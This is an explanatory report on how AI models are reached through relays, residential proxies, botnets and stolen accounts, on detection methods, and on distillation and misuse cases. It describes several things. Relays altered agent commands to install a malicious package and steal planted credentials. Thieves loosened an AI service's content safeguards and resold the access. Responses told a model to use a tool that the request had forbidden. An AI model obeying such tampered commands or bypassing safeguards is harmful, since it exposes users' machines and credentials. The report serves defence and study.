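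The study's evidence suggests that the relays behind the medical result served the genuine model, though people often cite that result as proof of fake models. The study used a fingerprinting method that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest. At all three relays, the closest match was the genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays may have switched off or cut back the model's reasoning to save money. The three relays' results were also nearly identical, which suggests a common supplier or a common setting, though the study couldn't establish the cause.

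Other combinations gave better evidence of substitution. Eleven of the 24 failed the fingerprint test, and three more matched the right model but deviated substantially from it. In a controlled trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged 3 per cent of cases without substitution and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. One relay charged 9 per cent more than OpenAI for GPT-4o mini, but its answers matched a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. When tested directly, Qwen scored within two percentage points of GPT-4o mini on a set of graduate-level science questions. On competition mathematics it scored 3 per cent to GPT-4o mini's 14 per cent, but a customer with easier questions might never have noticed the difference.

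A fingerprint match can still be wrong. At two relays, the model labelled "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, another small open model, yet its accuracy on competition mathematics fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this drop is much smaller than expected, and suggest that a substitute can score about as well as the claimed model on standard tests. It seems at least as likely that the relays used GPT-5 for some requests, or that the match was mistaken, since the closest model in a reference set isn't necessarily the one running.

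*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined ten commercial gateways. The researchers trained a program to recognise 24 models by features such as the correctness, length and structure of their answers, then put 55 questions to each gateway five times. The program recognised 97 per cent of the GPT-5 answers from OpenAI's own service. Nine gateways offered GPT-5. The program recognised more than 90 per cent of the answers from four of them, and 13 per cent from the gateway with the lowest score.

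They also held 25-turn conversations, giving the model an identity and a user's preference early on and asking for both at the end. GPT-4o remembered both in every trial through the official API, but the model served by one gateway usually failed. The gateway might have switched models or silently dropped the earlier part of the conversation to save tokens. Eight of the ten gateways charged what their published prices implied, one overcharged by 7.6 per cent, and another overcharged by 62.8 per cent.

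Lin and colleagues don't call these gateways covert relays, and some may be licensed aggregators. The prices suggest that the sample was largely outside the cut-price market. A test run that cost $2.27 at OpenAI cost between $6.07 and $10.14 at four gateways' published rates, although one of the four also returned much longer answers. The study does show that an intermediary can be opaque even if it isn't cheap.

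The newest audit, by Wu and colleagues, compared cheap relays with relays that charged at least roughly the official price. It tested each model on 25 questions that the model could usually answer and that cheaper models tended to miss. Seven of the ten cheap relays gave significantly different results from the official service for at least one model, as did two of the ten more expensive relays. At the worst relay, the model sold as "Claude Opus 5" answered 41 per cent of the questions correctly, while the real one answered them all. The difference between the price groups could be chance (*p* = 0.07), and in Zhang and colleagues' much smaller sample of providers, price didn't predict the loss of accuracy. Paying more may help a customer, but neither study gives strong evidence that it does.

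Relays also changed over time. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, six relays failed in both rounds, three failed only in the first and two only in the second. One of those last two charged the official price. When asked the same questions about recent events in the second round, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes responded that the events hadn't happened yet, as if part of its traffic were now going to an older model.

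The audit leaves out much of the market that matters most for region restrictions. Wu and colleagues sent all their requests from the United States and included only relays with an English interface that took cards or PayPal. A relay that serves Chinese customers in Chinese, or takes only cryptocurrency, might behave better or worse. Their test was also unlikely to detect a relay that replaces only some answers with those of a closely related model, so passing it doesn't prove that a relay is honest.

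Together, the audits make it very likely that some relay customers get something other than the model they chose. None of the audits used a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a percentage for the whole market. An investigator who finds that a relay advertised Claude, or even that customers paid for it, still can't be sure that Claude answered their requests.

### What customers hand over

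A relay can do more harm to a customer who uses an AI agent, a program that lets the model run commands on the customer's computer. Whoever controls the answers can use them to try to take over the computer.

BestHub's *What We Found in 428 AI Relay Services* summarises a test by researchers from UCSB, who ran an agent through each relay in an isolated environment. Nine relays altered commands, and one of these reordered letters in a software package's name so that the agent would install a malicious package. Seventeen appeared to steal decoy cloud credentials that the researchers had planted, and one took cryptocurrency. According to the summary, just over 6 per cent of the relays were malicious. This figure is a poor guide to the risk from paid relays, because 400 of the 428 were free relays from public communities and only one of the nine that altered commands was a paid service.

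Wu and colleagues looked for malicious additions in 3,332 responses from their relays and confirmed none. This doesn't contradict the other result, because their requests were short and harmless, contained no secrets and never let the model run anything. They warn that their test would have missed an attack that waits for credentials or a longer session. They did find 30 cases, across four relays, in which the response contained instructions to use a tool after the request had forbidden it. One relay produced 24 of these, and none occurred in the second round. The researchers had supplied a dummy tool for the test, and they couldn't tell whether the relay or the model had ignored the restriction.

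The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of State Security, the country's civilian intelligence agency, warned developers that others could exploit relay platforms to steal accounts and monitor developers' devices. The ministry told developers to use authorised platforms. It has its own reasons for wanting to keep Chinese code away from foreign services, but the technical risk it describes is real.

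Customers also give up some of the anonymity that the relay seems to offer, because the operator has to tell them apart to bill them. Markovic reports that the latest version of the most common program in Team Cymru's scan includes user management, per-user billing and prompt auditing. One relay tested by Wu and colleagues disabled three of the researchers' keys after the model had refused a request on safety grounds, though the researchers don't know why. An operator who wants to keep his accounts has a motive to get rid of customers whose requests might draw the provider's attention, and his records would show an investigator which customers those were.

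## What do residential proxies, botnets and stolen credentials add?

A relay hides its customers, but the provider still sees the IP address it connects from. If the relay runs on a rented server, that address belongs to a hosting company, which is unusual for a personal chat subscription. A residential proxy replaces it with a household's address. Stolen credentials give the relay a real customer's account with a legitimate payment history. Botnets mainly supply devices for the proxies, because proxy operators need devices in people's homes and malware is one way to get them.

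### How a home connection comes up for sale

The customer of a residential proxy service sends traffic to the operator's gateway server, which passes it to a device in someone's home. That device connects to the website or API, so the traffic appears to come from the home's IP address. *Beyond RTT* (Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues, 2026) reports that the major services all work this way. The traffic stays encrypted between the customer and the destination, so the home device can't read what it forwards. A proxy operator therefore normally learns much less than a relay operator, who can read every prompt.

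Some owners know their device is in such a network, because they installed an app that pays them for spare bandwidth. Many more get the proxy code inside another product. Operators pay app developers to include it in games, weather apps and free VPNs. *A Closer Exploration of Residential Proxies and CAPTCHA-Breaking Services*, by Yarochkin, Lin and colleagues, reports that in 2022 one operator offered developers four to six US cents for each monthly user, according to the operator's calculator. The paper also reports that people repackaged other authors' free software with proxy code added, and that some Android devices left the factory with the code preloaded.

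Proxy operators can often point to some form of user consent. Maynard Koch of the Technische Universität Dresden says in iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem* that some free VPNs put bandwidth sharing in their terms of service, which lets proxy companies call their addresses "ethically sourced". Few users read those terms. Whether such a network counts as a botnet depends on how much weight one gives to users' agreement to terms they haven't read.

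According to the IRS's *Authorities dismantle global malicious proxy service* (2026), SocksEscort infected home and small-business routers with malware and sold access to them as a residential proxy network. It was therefore both a proxy service and a botnet. Google also calls NetNut, a large commercial proxy network, a botnet, because its software reached smart TVs and streaming boxes without their owners understanding what it did.

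Customers usually pay by the gigabyte and choose the country they want to appear in. The IP address may change with every request or stay the same for up to an hour. Yarochkin and colleagues examined three services, and only one checked its customers' identities. The prices they listed in 2022 ranged from about $4 to $14 a gigabyte, and Ben Brundage of Synthient, a company that tracks proxies, says costs have been falling. Text uses little data, so residential proxies are cheap for someone using a language model. The 17 relays that Team Cymru saw contacting Anthropic exchanged about 82 gigabytes with it in eight days. Sending that data through residential proxies at the 2022 prices would have cost roughly $330 to $1,150.

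### What changes in the provider's view

A provider can look up any IP address in a database that gives its country and the kind of network it belongs to, such as a home internet company, a mobile carrier or a hosting firm. A residential proxy changes both the country and the network type that the provider sees, but not the account or the text of the requests.

| What the provider can examine | Relay on a rented server | The same relay behind a residential proxy | Stolen key |
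|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent country | The server's | The household's | Wherever the thief connects from |
| Apparent connection | Hosting company | Home or mobile internet | Whatever the thief uses |
| Account and payment | The operator's or a supplier's | The operator's or a supplier's | The victim's |
| Text of the requests | Visible | Visible | Visible |

The disguise is most useful for consumer subscriptions, which people normally use from homes, offices and phones. Software that calls an API usually runs in a data centre, so a company whose API traffic came from hundreds of home connections would look stranger than one whose traffic came from a hosting firm.

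### How defenders recognise proxied traffic

The simplest detection method is address reputation. Specialist companies record the addresses that proxy services use and sell lists of them. One of them, IPinfo, told iTnews that it had found nearly 79 million unique addresses across six proxy providers in 90 days. A listed address has been in a proxy pool, but a particular request from it may not have come through the proxy, because the household's own traffic uses the same address.

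Defenders also look for signals that don't fit together. An account may have a phone number from one country and an IP address in another, or its IP address may move between continents within an hour. Cloudflare, which sells bot detection, told iTnews that it can tell automated traffic from human traffic by many features besides the IP address. But automated traffic can be legitimate on an API, and a legitimate user who is travelling can also produce a mismatch.

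A more direct test is to time the replies at the start of an encrypted connection. The connection begins with one exchange that opens the link and another that sets up the encryption. Without a proxy, the same machine answers both, and the two replies take about the same time. With a residential proxy, the home device answers the first, but the second reply has to come from the customer's own computer through the gateway, so it arrives noticeably later.

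In 2022, Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues tested this in *BADPASS*. For 110 days, 22 rented servers around the world contacted one another, both directly and through four commercial proxy services. This produced 92.7 million usable connections. The test flagged a connection as proxied if the gap between the two replies exceeded 50 milliseconds. It wrongly flagged 0.04 per cent of direct connections and missed 1.93 per cent of proxied ones.

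A provider should expect worse results than the experiment's. The direct connections in the experiment ran between data centres, but real customers use crowded home wifi and mobile networks, where delays vary more. The researchers also chose the 50-millisecond threshold after trying several values.

Ali and colleagues trained a program to recognise proxied connections from what a server can see in their first 20 packets, the small units in which data travels. They then varied the share of proxied traffic in the test but kept the same 2,000 direct connections. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

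| Proxied connections in the test | Caught | Direct connections wrongly flagged | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | 4 | 96% |
| 60 | 59 | 4 | 94% |
| 20 | 20 | 4 | 83% |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 71% |

The program's false-positive rate was 0.2 per cent throughout, but a larger share of its flags were wrong as proxied traffic became rarer. If one connection in a thousand were proxied, about two in three flags would be wrong at the same error rates. A provider that suspended accounts on this evidence alone would mostly suspend legitimate customers.

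The last row of the table is based on only ten proxied connections, so the 71 per cent is uncertain. The study covered one proxy service, and its "direct" traffic came from scripts running on an emulated phone, whereas real households run many devices at once.

Neither study settles how well timing tests would work against an operator trying to evade them. Chiapponi and colleagues argued that evasion would be impractical because operators don't fully control the home devices. When Ali and colleagues simulated deliberate disguise, the detection rate of an earlier timing method fell from 99 to 8 per cent. Their experiment tested detection by an internet company watching the home device, but they expected similar effects at the server. They also noted that nobody had yet seen proxy services using sophisticated disguises, probably because few networks were trying to block them.

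Ramesh, Winter and colleagues (2024) present the timing method in *CalcuLatency* as a first step for labelling connections through distant proxies. They note that many people use VPNs for privacy and are not attackers. Such a label therefore justifies checking the rest of an account's behaviour, but not closing the account on that basis alone.

### Why blocking an address hits other people

When a household device becomes an exit for a proxy network, the proxy traffic affects the reputation of the internet connection everyone in the home uses. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) warns that owners can have their own legitimate traffic flagged or blocked. They may not know why, since the cause could be a device such as a streaming box.

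The damage can also spread beyond the home. IPv4, the older internet addressing system, has too few addresses, so many internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) measures how common this is, using records from a large content delivery network, a company that serves websites from machines close to their visitors.

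Their test for sharing needs only the number of requests from each address in each hour. One household's traffic is jumpy, but the combined traffic of many households rises and falls smoothly over the day. The researchers classed an address as massively shared if a 24-hour cycle dominated its traffic and three simple waves could account for more than 70 per cent of the variation. Combined traffic from an American internet company's single-household addresses consistently passed this test once it covered about 75 of them.

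Hsu and colleagues found that during one week in July 2025, between 1 and 3 per cent of active IPv4 addresses were massively shared, depending on the country, and that those addresses produced between 25 and 54 per cent of IPv4 traffic. A blocklist with very few addresses can therefore shut out many people. One infected television could be enough to get a carrier's shared address listed. Blocking would also affect some smaller countries more, because their rates of sharing were particularly high.

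Blocking hosting companies instead can also block ordinary users. About 14 per cent of massively shared traffic came from cloud networks, largely because of proxy services that run there, including privacy features that people use on their phones. IPv6, the newer addressing system, would ease the problem, since the researchers found that massive sharing was rare there outside some mobile networks. But only 55 per cent of the top internet companies with massively shared IPv4 addresses had deployed IPv6.

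### What happened when defenders took networks down

On 28 January 2026 Google announced action against IPIDEA, a Chinese company that ran one of the world's largest residential proxy networks. Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) reported that Google had moved to remove the domains IPIDEA used. *Google targets IPIDEA in crackdown on global residential proxy networks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Google and its partners also shared technical details of the proxy code, and that Android's built-in protection began removing apps containing it. Google said the operation had cut the pool of devices by millions. Google had seen more than 550 hacking and espionage groups use IPIDEA's addresses in a single week in January, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*.

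All those figures come from Google. An outside count suggests that IPIDEA inflated its own figures. Before the action, its website advertised nearly 900,000 proxies in Australia and almost 150,000 in New Zealand, but Synthient told iTnews that it had seen 50,902 IPIDEA addresses across both countries in a week. Synthient may have counted after the action, which would explain part of the gap, but Brundage says proxy companies typically exaggerate.

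IPinfo's data showed an immediate drop of more than 99.8 per cent in active addresses at two linked brands. Yet the servers behind those brands kept running, and the network resumed work without the domain names it had lost. Removing a brand also doesn't stop other services from selling access to the same devices. Between 74 and 88 per cent of the addresses at IPIDEA's affiliated services also appeared in at least 11 other services, and one address appeared in 101 pools.

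In July 2026, Google acted with the FBI, the network company Lumen and others against NetNut, whose network it estimated at 2 million devices or more. Google disabled the accounts that NetNut used to control its software and again claimed to have removed millions of devices from the pool. But Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledged that after the January action, operators who lost devices had bought capacity from competitors and become resellers. It now wants to target the infrastructure of several connected operators at once. Lumen likewise describes the trade as a supply chain that restocks quickly after a disruption.

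On 19 March 2026, the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the botnets had compromised more than three million devices, such as routers and web cameras, and that American investigators seized domains and virtual servers. Lumen told The Hacker News (2026) that it had cut off traffic to nearly 1,000 servers that had controlled Aisuru and then Kimwolf. KrebsOnSecurity also reports that Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man in May on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf.

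Kimwolf had grown by infecting devices through proxy networks. A home router normally blocks outsiders from reaching devices on the home network, but a proxy device is already inside that network. Kimwolf's operators exploited a flaw in IPIDEA's system to connect through the proxy device and infect other devices on the same network. They infected roughly two million devices this way, according to SecurityWeek. IPIDEA said it closed this access quickly after Synthient reported the flaw in December 2025. JackSkid also grew through proxy networks, and averaged more than 150,000 victims a day in early March, by Lumen's count.

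Even a household that knowingly rented out its bandwidth may have ended up with devices in a botnet it never agreed to join. Seizing the control servers stops the operator's commands but doesn't clean the infected machines, and someone else can compromise them again if the weakness remains.

### Do these networks carry traffic to frontier models?

Team Cymru recorded relays exchanging data with Anthropic's API, which is direct evidence of their use. The evidence for residential proxies is mainly that their sellers sponsor the most common relay program, presumably because relay operators buy from them. This is a good reason to think some relay traffic reaches providers through home internet connections, but Team Cymru's published findings, as Markovic reports them, don't include any observed cases.

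Official statements about "proxies" are weaker evidence of residential proxy use than they seem. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, applies the term to commercial services that resell access to models. The White House memo's "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" were accounts, not home connections. ASIS International wrote that a House committee report had found Chinese users kept their access through "proxies, resellers, and overseas intermediaries", which does not specify the kind of proxy. The best-documented link between residential proxies and AI is AI companies' own use of them. According to iTnews, some use home connections to collect web pages for training after websites block their data centres.

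The evidence that botnets are used to reach frontier models is only indirect. CyberScoop reports that botnet operators sold access to infected devices, and Google found botnet components that fed NetNut's proxy pool. Proxy sellers also advertise to relay operators. These links are plausible, but they are not direct evidence of a request travelling from an infected device to a frontier model. Investigators have documented Aisuru and Kimwolf mainly as tools for flooding websites with traffic, and a count of three million infected devices is not evidence that those devices are used to reach Claude.

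### When the victim is a legitimate customer

Someone who steals an API key or takes over a cloud account doesn't need to pass any sign-up checks, because the customer has already passed them. The customer also pays for the thief's usage. Region restrictions and ownership rules don't help much, since the account holder is in a permitted country and has permitted owners.

Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 gives direct evidence of access through stolen credentials, though it rests on Microsoft's own claims. Microsoft sued in December 2024 and in February 2025 named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said the group had collected customer credentials exposed in public sources and used them to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. The group then allegedly altered what the services would do and resold the access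 with instructions for making harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities. Its customers seem to have wanted to get around content safeguards, so the case doesn't show how often people use stolen accounts to get around country restrictions.

Keys leaked in published software may be a weaker source of access than expected. Intezer searched files submitted to a malware-scanning service and found 647 distinct keys for AI providers. About 99.5 per cent no longer worked. The three that still worked were all for Google's Gemini and had been exposed by careless app developers. Intezer suspects that providers search the same files and cancel any keys they find. However, many of the files were old, so the result is weak evidence of how long a freshly stolen key lasts.

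A badly secured gateway can expose an account without revealing its key. Companies run gateways so that staff can reach several providers' models through one server, which stores the keys. Intezer found gateways open to the internet with access to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and several that offered only Claude. It treated a list of available models as proof that the keys behind it worked. This may overcount working keys, because a gateway can produce such a list from its own settings. The other open servers in Intezer's survey mostly ran freely downloadable models on the owner's hardware, so using them costs the owner money but doesn't give access to a restricted model.

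Attackers are looking for exposed AI systems. The security company GreyNoise set up a fake one and logged 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*. Rescana (2026), another security company, traced the largest wave to rented servers rather than household addresses. It added that, as of that January, nobody had publicly confirmed any major model abuse resulting from that wave. Willison says fear of large bills has made him cautious about putting his own AI applications online.

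It is unclear how much of this supply reaches the relays. Team Cymru believes that the account sellers who advertise to relay operators get their credentials by exploiting promotional offers and "possibly" through theft. The two kinds of account would look different to an investigator, because one opened to collect free credits has no earlier history, while a stolen one has months of normal use that suddenly changes. The owner of a stolen account can also identify which requests were theirs, and has a strong reason to help if they are billed for the rest.

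## Who has been found using these routes, and for what?

Anthropic has published most of the cases that link a named actor to these routes. It described three distillation campaigns in February 2026. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* dates to 10 September, adds more laboratories, weapons engineers, police units, propagandists, spies, virologists and thieves. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show how common each kind of use is. Other providers have also reported attacks. Lawfare mentions one in which someone sent 100,000 queries to Gemini.

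### Rival laboratories

In February, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude (an exchange is one request and its answer) made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, also wanted data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions and grade answers to guide the training of its own model.

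Anthropic used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's campaign to specific researchers there, and matched the metadata from Moonshot's campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. It linked MiniMax to a campaign through metadata and infrastructure, and found that the timing fitted the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the MiniMax traffic moved to it within 24 hours. This shows that somebody was following Anthropic's releases closely, but a reseller's ordinary customers might also switch quickly, so the infrastructure and product plans are better evidence that MiniMax was responsible. Anthropic summarised this evidence without publishing the underlying records.

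The September figures are much larger. The table gives Anthropic's counts for the five laboratories where it published one.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Accounts and route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Two account pools, one of nearly 5,000 accounts behind residential proxies |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | A proxy network, with 5,380 accounts in one operation |
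| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Some requests through accounts that also served Alibaba |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 accounts in rotation during one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 accounts, through proxy services |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the campaigns. Alibaba's total is twelve times as large as DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's campaign averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than half of Alibaba's daily average if Alibaba's campaign ran for the full three months. The growth since February may be partly due to Anthropic getting better at detecting copying.

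Anthropic says traffic from Alibaba's campaign reached its model through residential proxies. Team Cymru's findings on relays included no such statement from a provider. Anthropic says the accounts also used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to the second.

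Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator who finds a fraudulent account still has to work out which laboratory sent each request. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its September attributions, but it explains the evidence for them less fully than it did in February.

High volume alone doesn't show that a user is an AI laboratory either. A Chinese app studio reached Claude through resellers in China and used it to play thousands of invented people in more than 20 dating apps. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or roughly 170,000 a day, which is not far below Zhipu's rate. The studio wanted to deceive lonely Americans into paying for more messages. Anthropic doesn't accuse it of training a model.

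A laboratory can also buy Claude's answers to other people's requests. According to Anthropic, SenseTime's training data included conversations bought from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges with Claude. Qian had written that such logs "may" have become a commodity, and SenseTime was reportedly a buyer.

Anthropic also says MiniMax set up a relay through a shell company. It infers that the relay was meant to collect training data, because it sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. That is weak evidence of purpose, since any relay might specialise in models its customers can't easily buy elsewhere. MiniMax's ownership would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic doesn't say how it linked the shell company to MiniMax.

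### Customers who did not know they were using Claude

The relay audits found customers who had paid for an American model and probably received a cheaper one. Anthropic reports that at Moonshot and DeepSeek, requests from customers who had chosen a Chinese model went to Claude.

In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, mostly to Opus, one of Anthropic's more capable model lines, and presented the answers to customers as Kimi's. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Most of the 5,380 accounts it used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. This somewhat supports Qian's suspicion about Singapore's high use of Claude, though Anthropic doesn't say what share of the country's traffic came from such accounts.

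DeepSeek singled out customers who reached its models through certain programming tools and sent some of their requests to Opus. Xiaomi instead answered its users with its own model and later replayed their conversations through Claude to make training data. Anthropic found names, contact details and company data from hundreds of Xiaomi's users in that traffic.

Some of the forwarded material was sensitive state information. One person, who Anthropic believes was affiliated with China's armed forces, gave Kimi surveillance data on a single individual, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Engineers building a case system for a Chinese city's police used DeepSeek, as did someone handling data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry. That person's requests exposed working passwords for a government database.

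None of these people had tried to reach Claude, and some may have chosen a Chinese model to keep the data away from Americans. Military data in a request to Claude is therefore not enough to show that an army has been using Claude. All of this comes from Anthropic, and an outsider would need either side's logs to check it.

### What three US agencies alleged

On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic's second report, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists the advisory as AA26-251A. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which is Zhipu's name outside China. They alleged that these companies had extracted billions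 of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok, across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes allegations that Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its Qwen models at customer service and multi-step tasks. StepFun allegedly sought programming ability from several Claude and GPT-5 models, and Z.AI allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop reasoning. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* puts the number of American models Moonshot allegedly used at 18.

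The routes are broadly those researchers had already described. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* lists the providers' own APIs, cloud providers, third-party aggregators, shared premium subscriptions and proxy networks. The agencies also described relays, which they called "transfer stations". Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* quotes them as saying that aggregators "automatically obfuscate user metadata". Even a licensed aggregator that knows who its customer is can therefore hide that customer from the provider.

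According to SecureWorld, StepFun allegedly pooled its own employees' accounts and spread the work among them, so it needed no outside reseller. The agencies also said that operators automatically switched routes when a provider blocked one, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The agencies advised providers to look for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, to share what they find with cloud platforms and aggregators as well as with one another, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. SecureWorld explains that an altered answer might contain less reasoning, or reach the correct result by another path. The provider would tell legitimate safety researchers about the alterations, but not the suspected account.

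The Next Web objects that each false positive would be an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and can't know it. Relays make this worse, because one account may carry requests from both a laboratory and a student. Silent changes would also complicate audits of relays, because poor answers might come from a cheaper model substituted by the relay or from a deliberate change by the provider.

The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that they presented no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop paraphrases the charge as a practice "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by China's leaders, though tacit encouragement is a stronger claim than awareness.

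### What the accused say and what others can confirm

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web, which cites Bloomberg. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The embassy's replies reject the accusations as a whole without addressing any particular account, date or payment, so they neither weaken the technical evidence nor help an outsider assess it.

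The advisory gives Anthropic some support, since the agencies independently decided to publicly accuse five of the laboratories that Anthropic accuses. But part of their evidence seems to have come from the providers. The agencies cited industry disclosures about networks of tens of thousands of accounts, and repeated Anthropic's February report that MiniMax moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Where the advisory and Anthropic agree on such points, both may rest on the same evidence.

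The agencies named StepFun, which Anthropic did not, and left out Xiaomi and SenseTime, which Anthropic did name. Their list of targets includes GPT, Gemini and Grok, so they must have had sources besides Anthropic's reports. In February, Anthropic said industry partners had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms, but it didn't identify the partners or the cases.

The accounts are hardest to reconcile over Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models. The agencies said Moonshot had extracted data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Two days later, Anthropic wrote that only one distillation case in its report involved a model of that class. The report describes an attempt on Fable by Zhipu, which targeted the model's hacking capabilities and gave up when the safeguards hindered it. Anthropic's report may not cover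 everything Moonshot did, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

### How much did the copied answers contribute?

The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Anthropic had argued in February that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare the results. Only the laboratories have the data to do this. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can greatly improve a model's programming, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It gives no figures, and the finding would not show how much the data improved a particular Chinese model.

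Anthropic makes a more specific claim about Alibaba, that it used transcripts of Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic also describes uses beyond ordinary copying, saying that Zhipu had Claude judge answers, filter training data and write practice tasks, and that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its internal software for building models. Counting exchanges treats all these uses alike, although an hour of good engineering advice might help a laboratory more than thousands of sample answers.

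DeepSeek's case shows how hard it is to tell which outputs were used to train which model. The agencies said its campaign fed the training of V3 and R1, and that the $5.6 million training cost reported for V3 was misleading because it left out data acquired by distillation. SecureWorld notes that the agencies offered no independent accounting of the cost. V3 first appeared in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Several models on the agencies' list for DeepSeek, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out later in 2025, so their answers could have gone into later versions of V3 and R1 but not the originals. The older GPT-4 models on the list could have contributed to the originals.

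The accusers also have a stake in the answer. Anthropic sells a competing product and supports export controls on chips, and it used the distillation campaigns to argue that Chinese progress doesn't prove the controls have failed. It also says that extraction on this scale needs advanced chips, which implies that copying alone is not enough. CyberScoop adds that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers over their own training data, and that distillation is common in legitimate research.

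An analyst quoted by ASIS International says that such beliefs shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not". There is good reason to believe that several laboratories collected Claude's answers in bulk, and fairly good reason to think they trained on them. The published evidence doesn't establish the much larger claim that these answers were the core of the laboratories' success.

### Soldiers, police, propagandists and spies

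In the September report, state-linked users have far fewer accounts than the laboratories. The table lists the main cases connected with China, Russia, Iran or Yemen, and the route if Anthropic states it.

| Who, in Anthropic's assessment | Purpose | Route to Claude | Main published basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons cell in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Not stated | Not explained |
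| Person tied to a Chinese arms manufacturer | Anti-torpedo system | Not stated | Content of the work; no entity named |
| Chinese defence researcher | Software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences | Not stated | Account metadata and flagged content |
| Chinese defence intelligence writer | Reports on directed-energy weapons | Not stated | Self-description and working methods |
| Freelance team in Russia | Autonomous drone swarm | Rented servers | Ties to a regional university |
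| Buyer at a Moscow design bureau | Goods for defence customers | VPN | Self-description and orders |
| Chinese police and state security users | Watching petitioners and dissidents | Same VPN exit in two of three cases | Content of the work |
| Chinese contractor | Tracking and recruiting Uyghurs in Syria | Not stated | Collection priorities; low confidence |
| Three Iranian propaganda bodies | Influence campaigns | VPNs and foreign phone numbers | Users' own statements and public records |
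| Iranian security units | Surveillance software | Not stated | Work for state customers |
| People writing for Russian state media | Articles and broadcast scripts | Not stated | Matches with published content |
| Russian espionage group | Hacking Ukrainian and European governments | Not stated | Methods, targets and public reporting |
| Hackers in Changsha, China | Intrusions and research on software flaws | Not stated | Two operators' identities as students |

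Anthropic gives a specific route in only four of these thirteen cases. It says more generally that people running influence operations hid behind VPNs, rotated accounts and third-party services that masked their addresses. If Anthropic gives no route for a case, an investigator shouldn't assume that a relay was used. For example, the Changsha group used commercial proxies to collect web pages, but Anthropic doesn't say the group used them to reach Claude.

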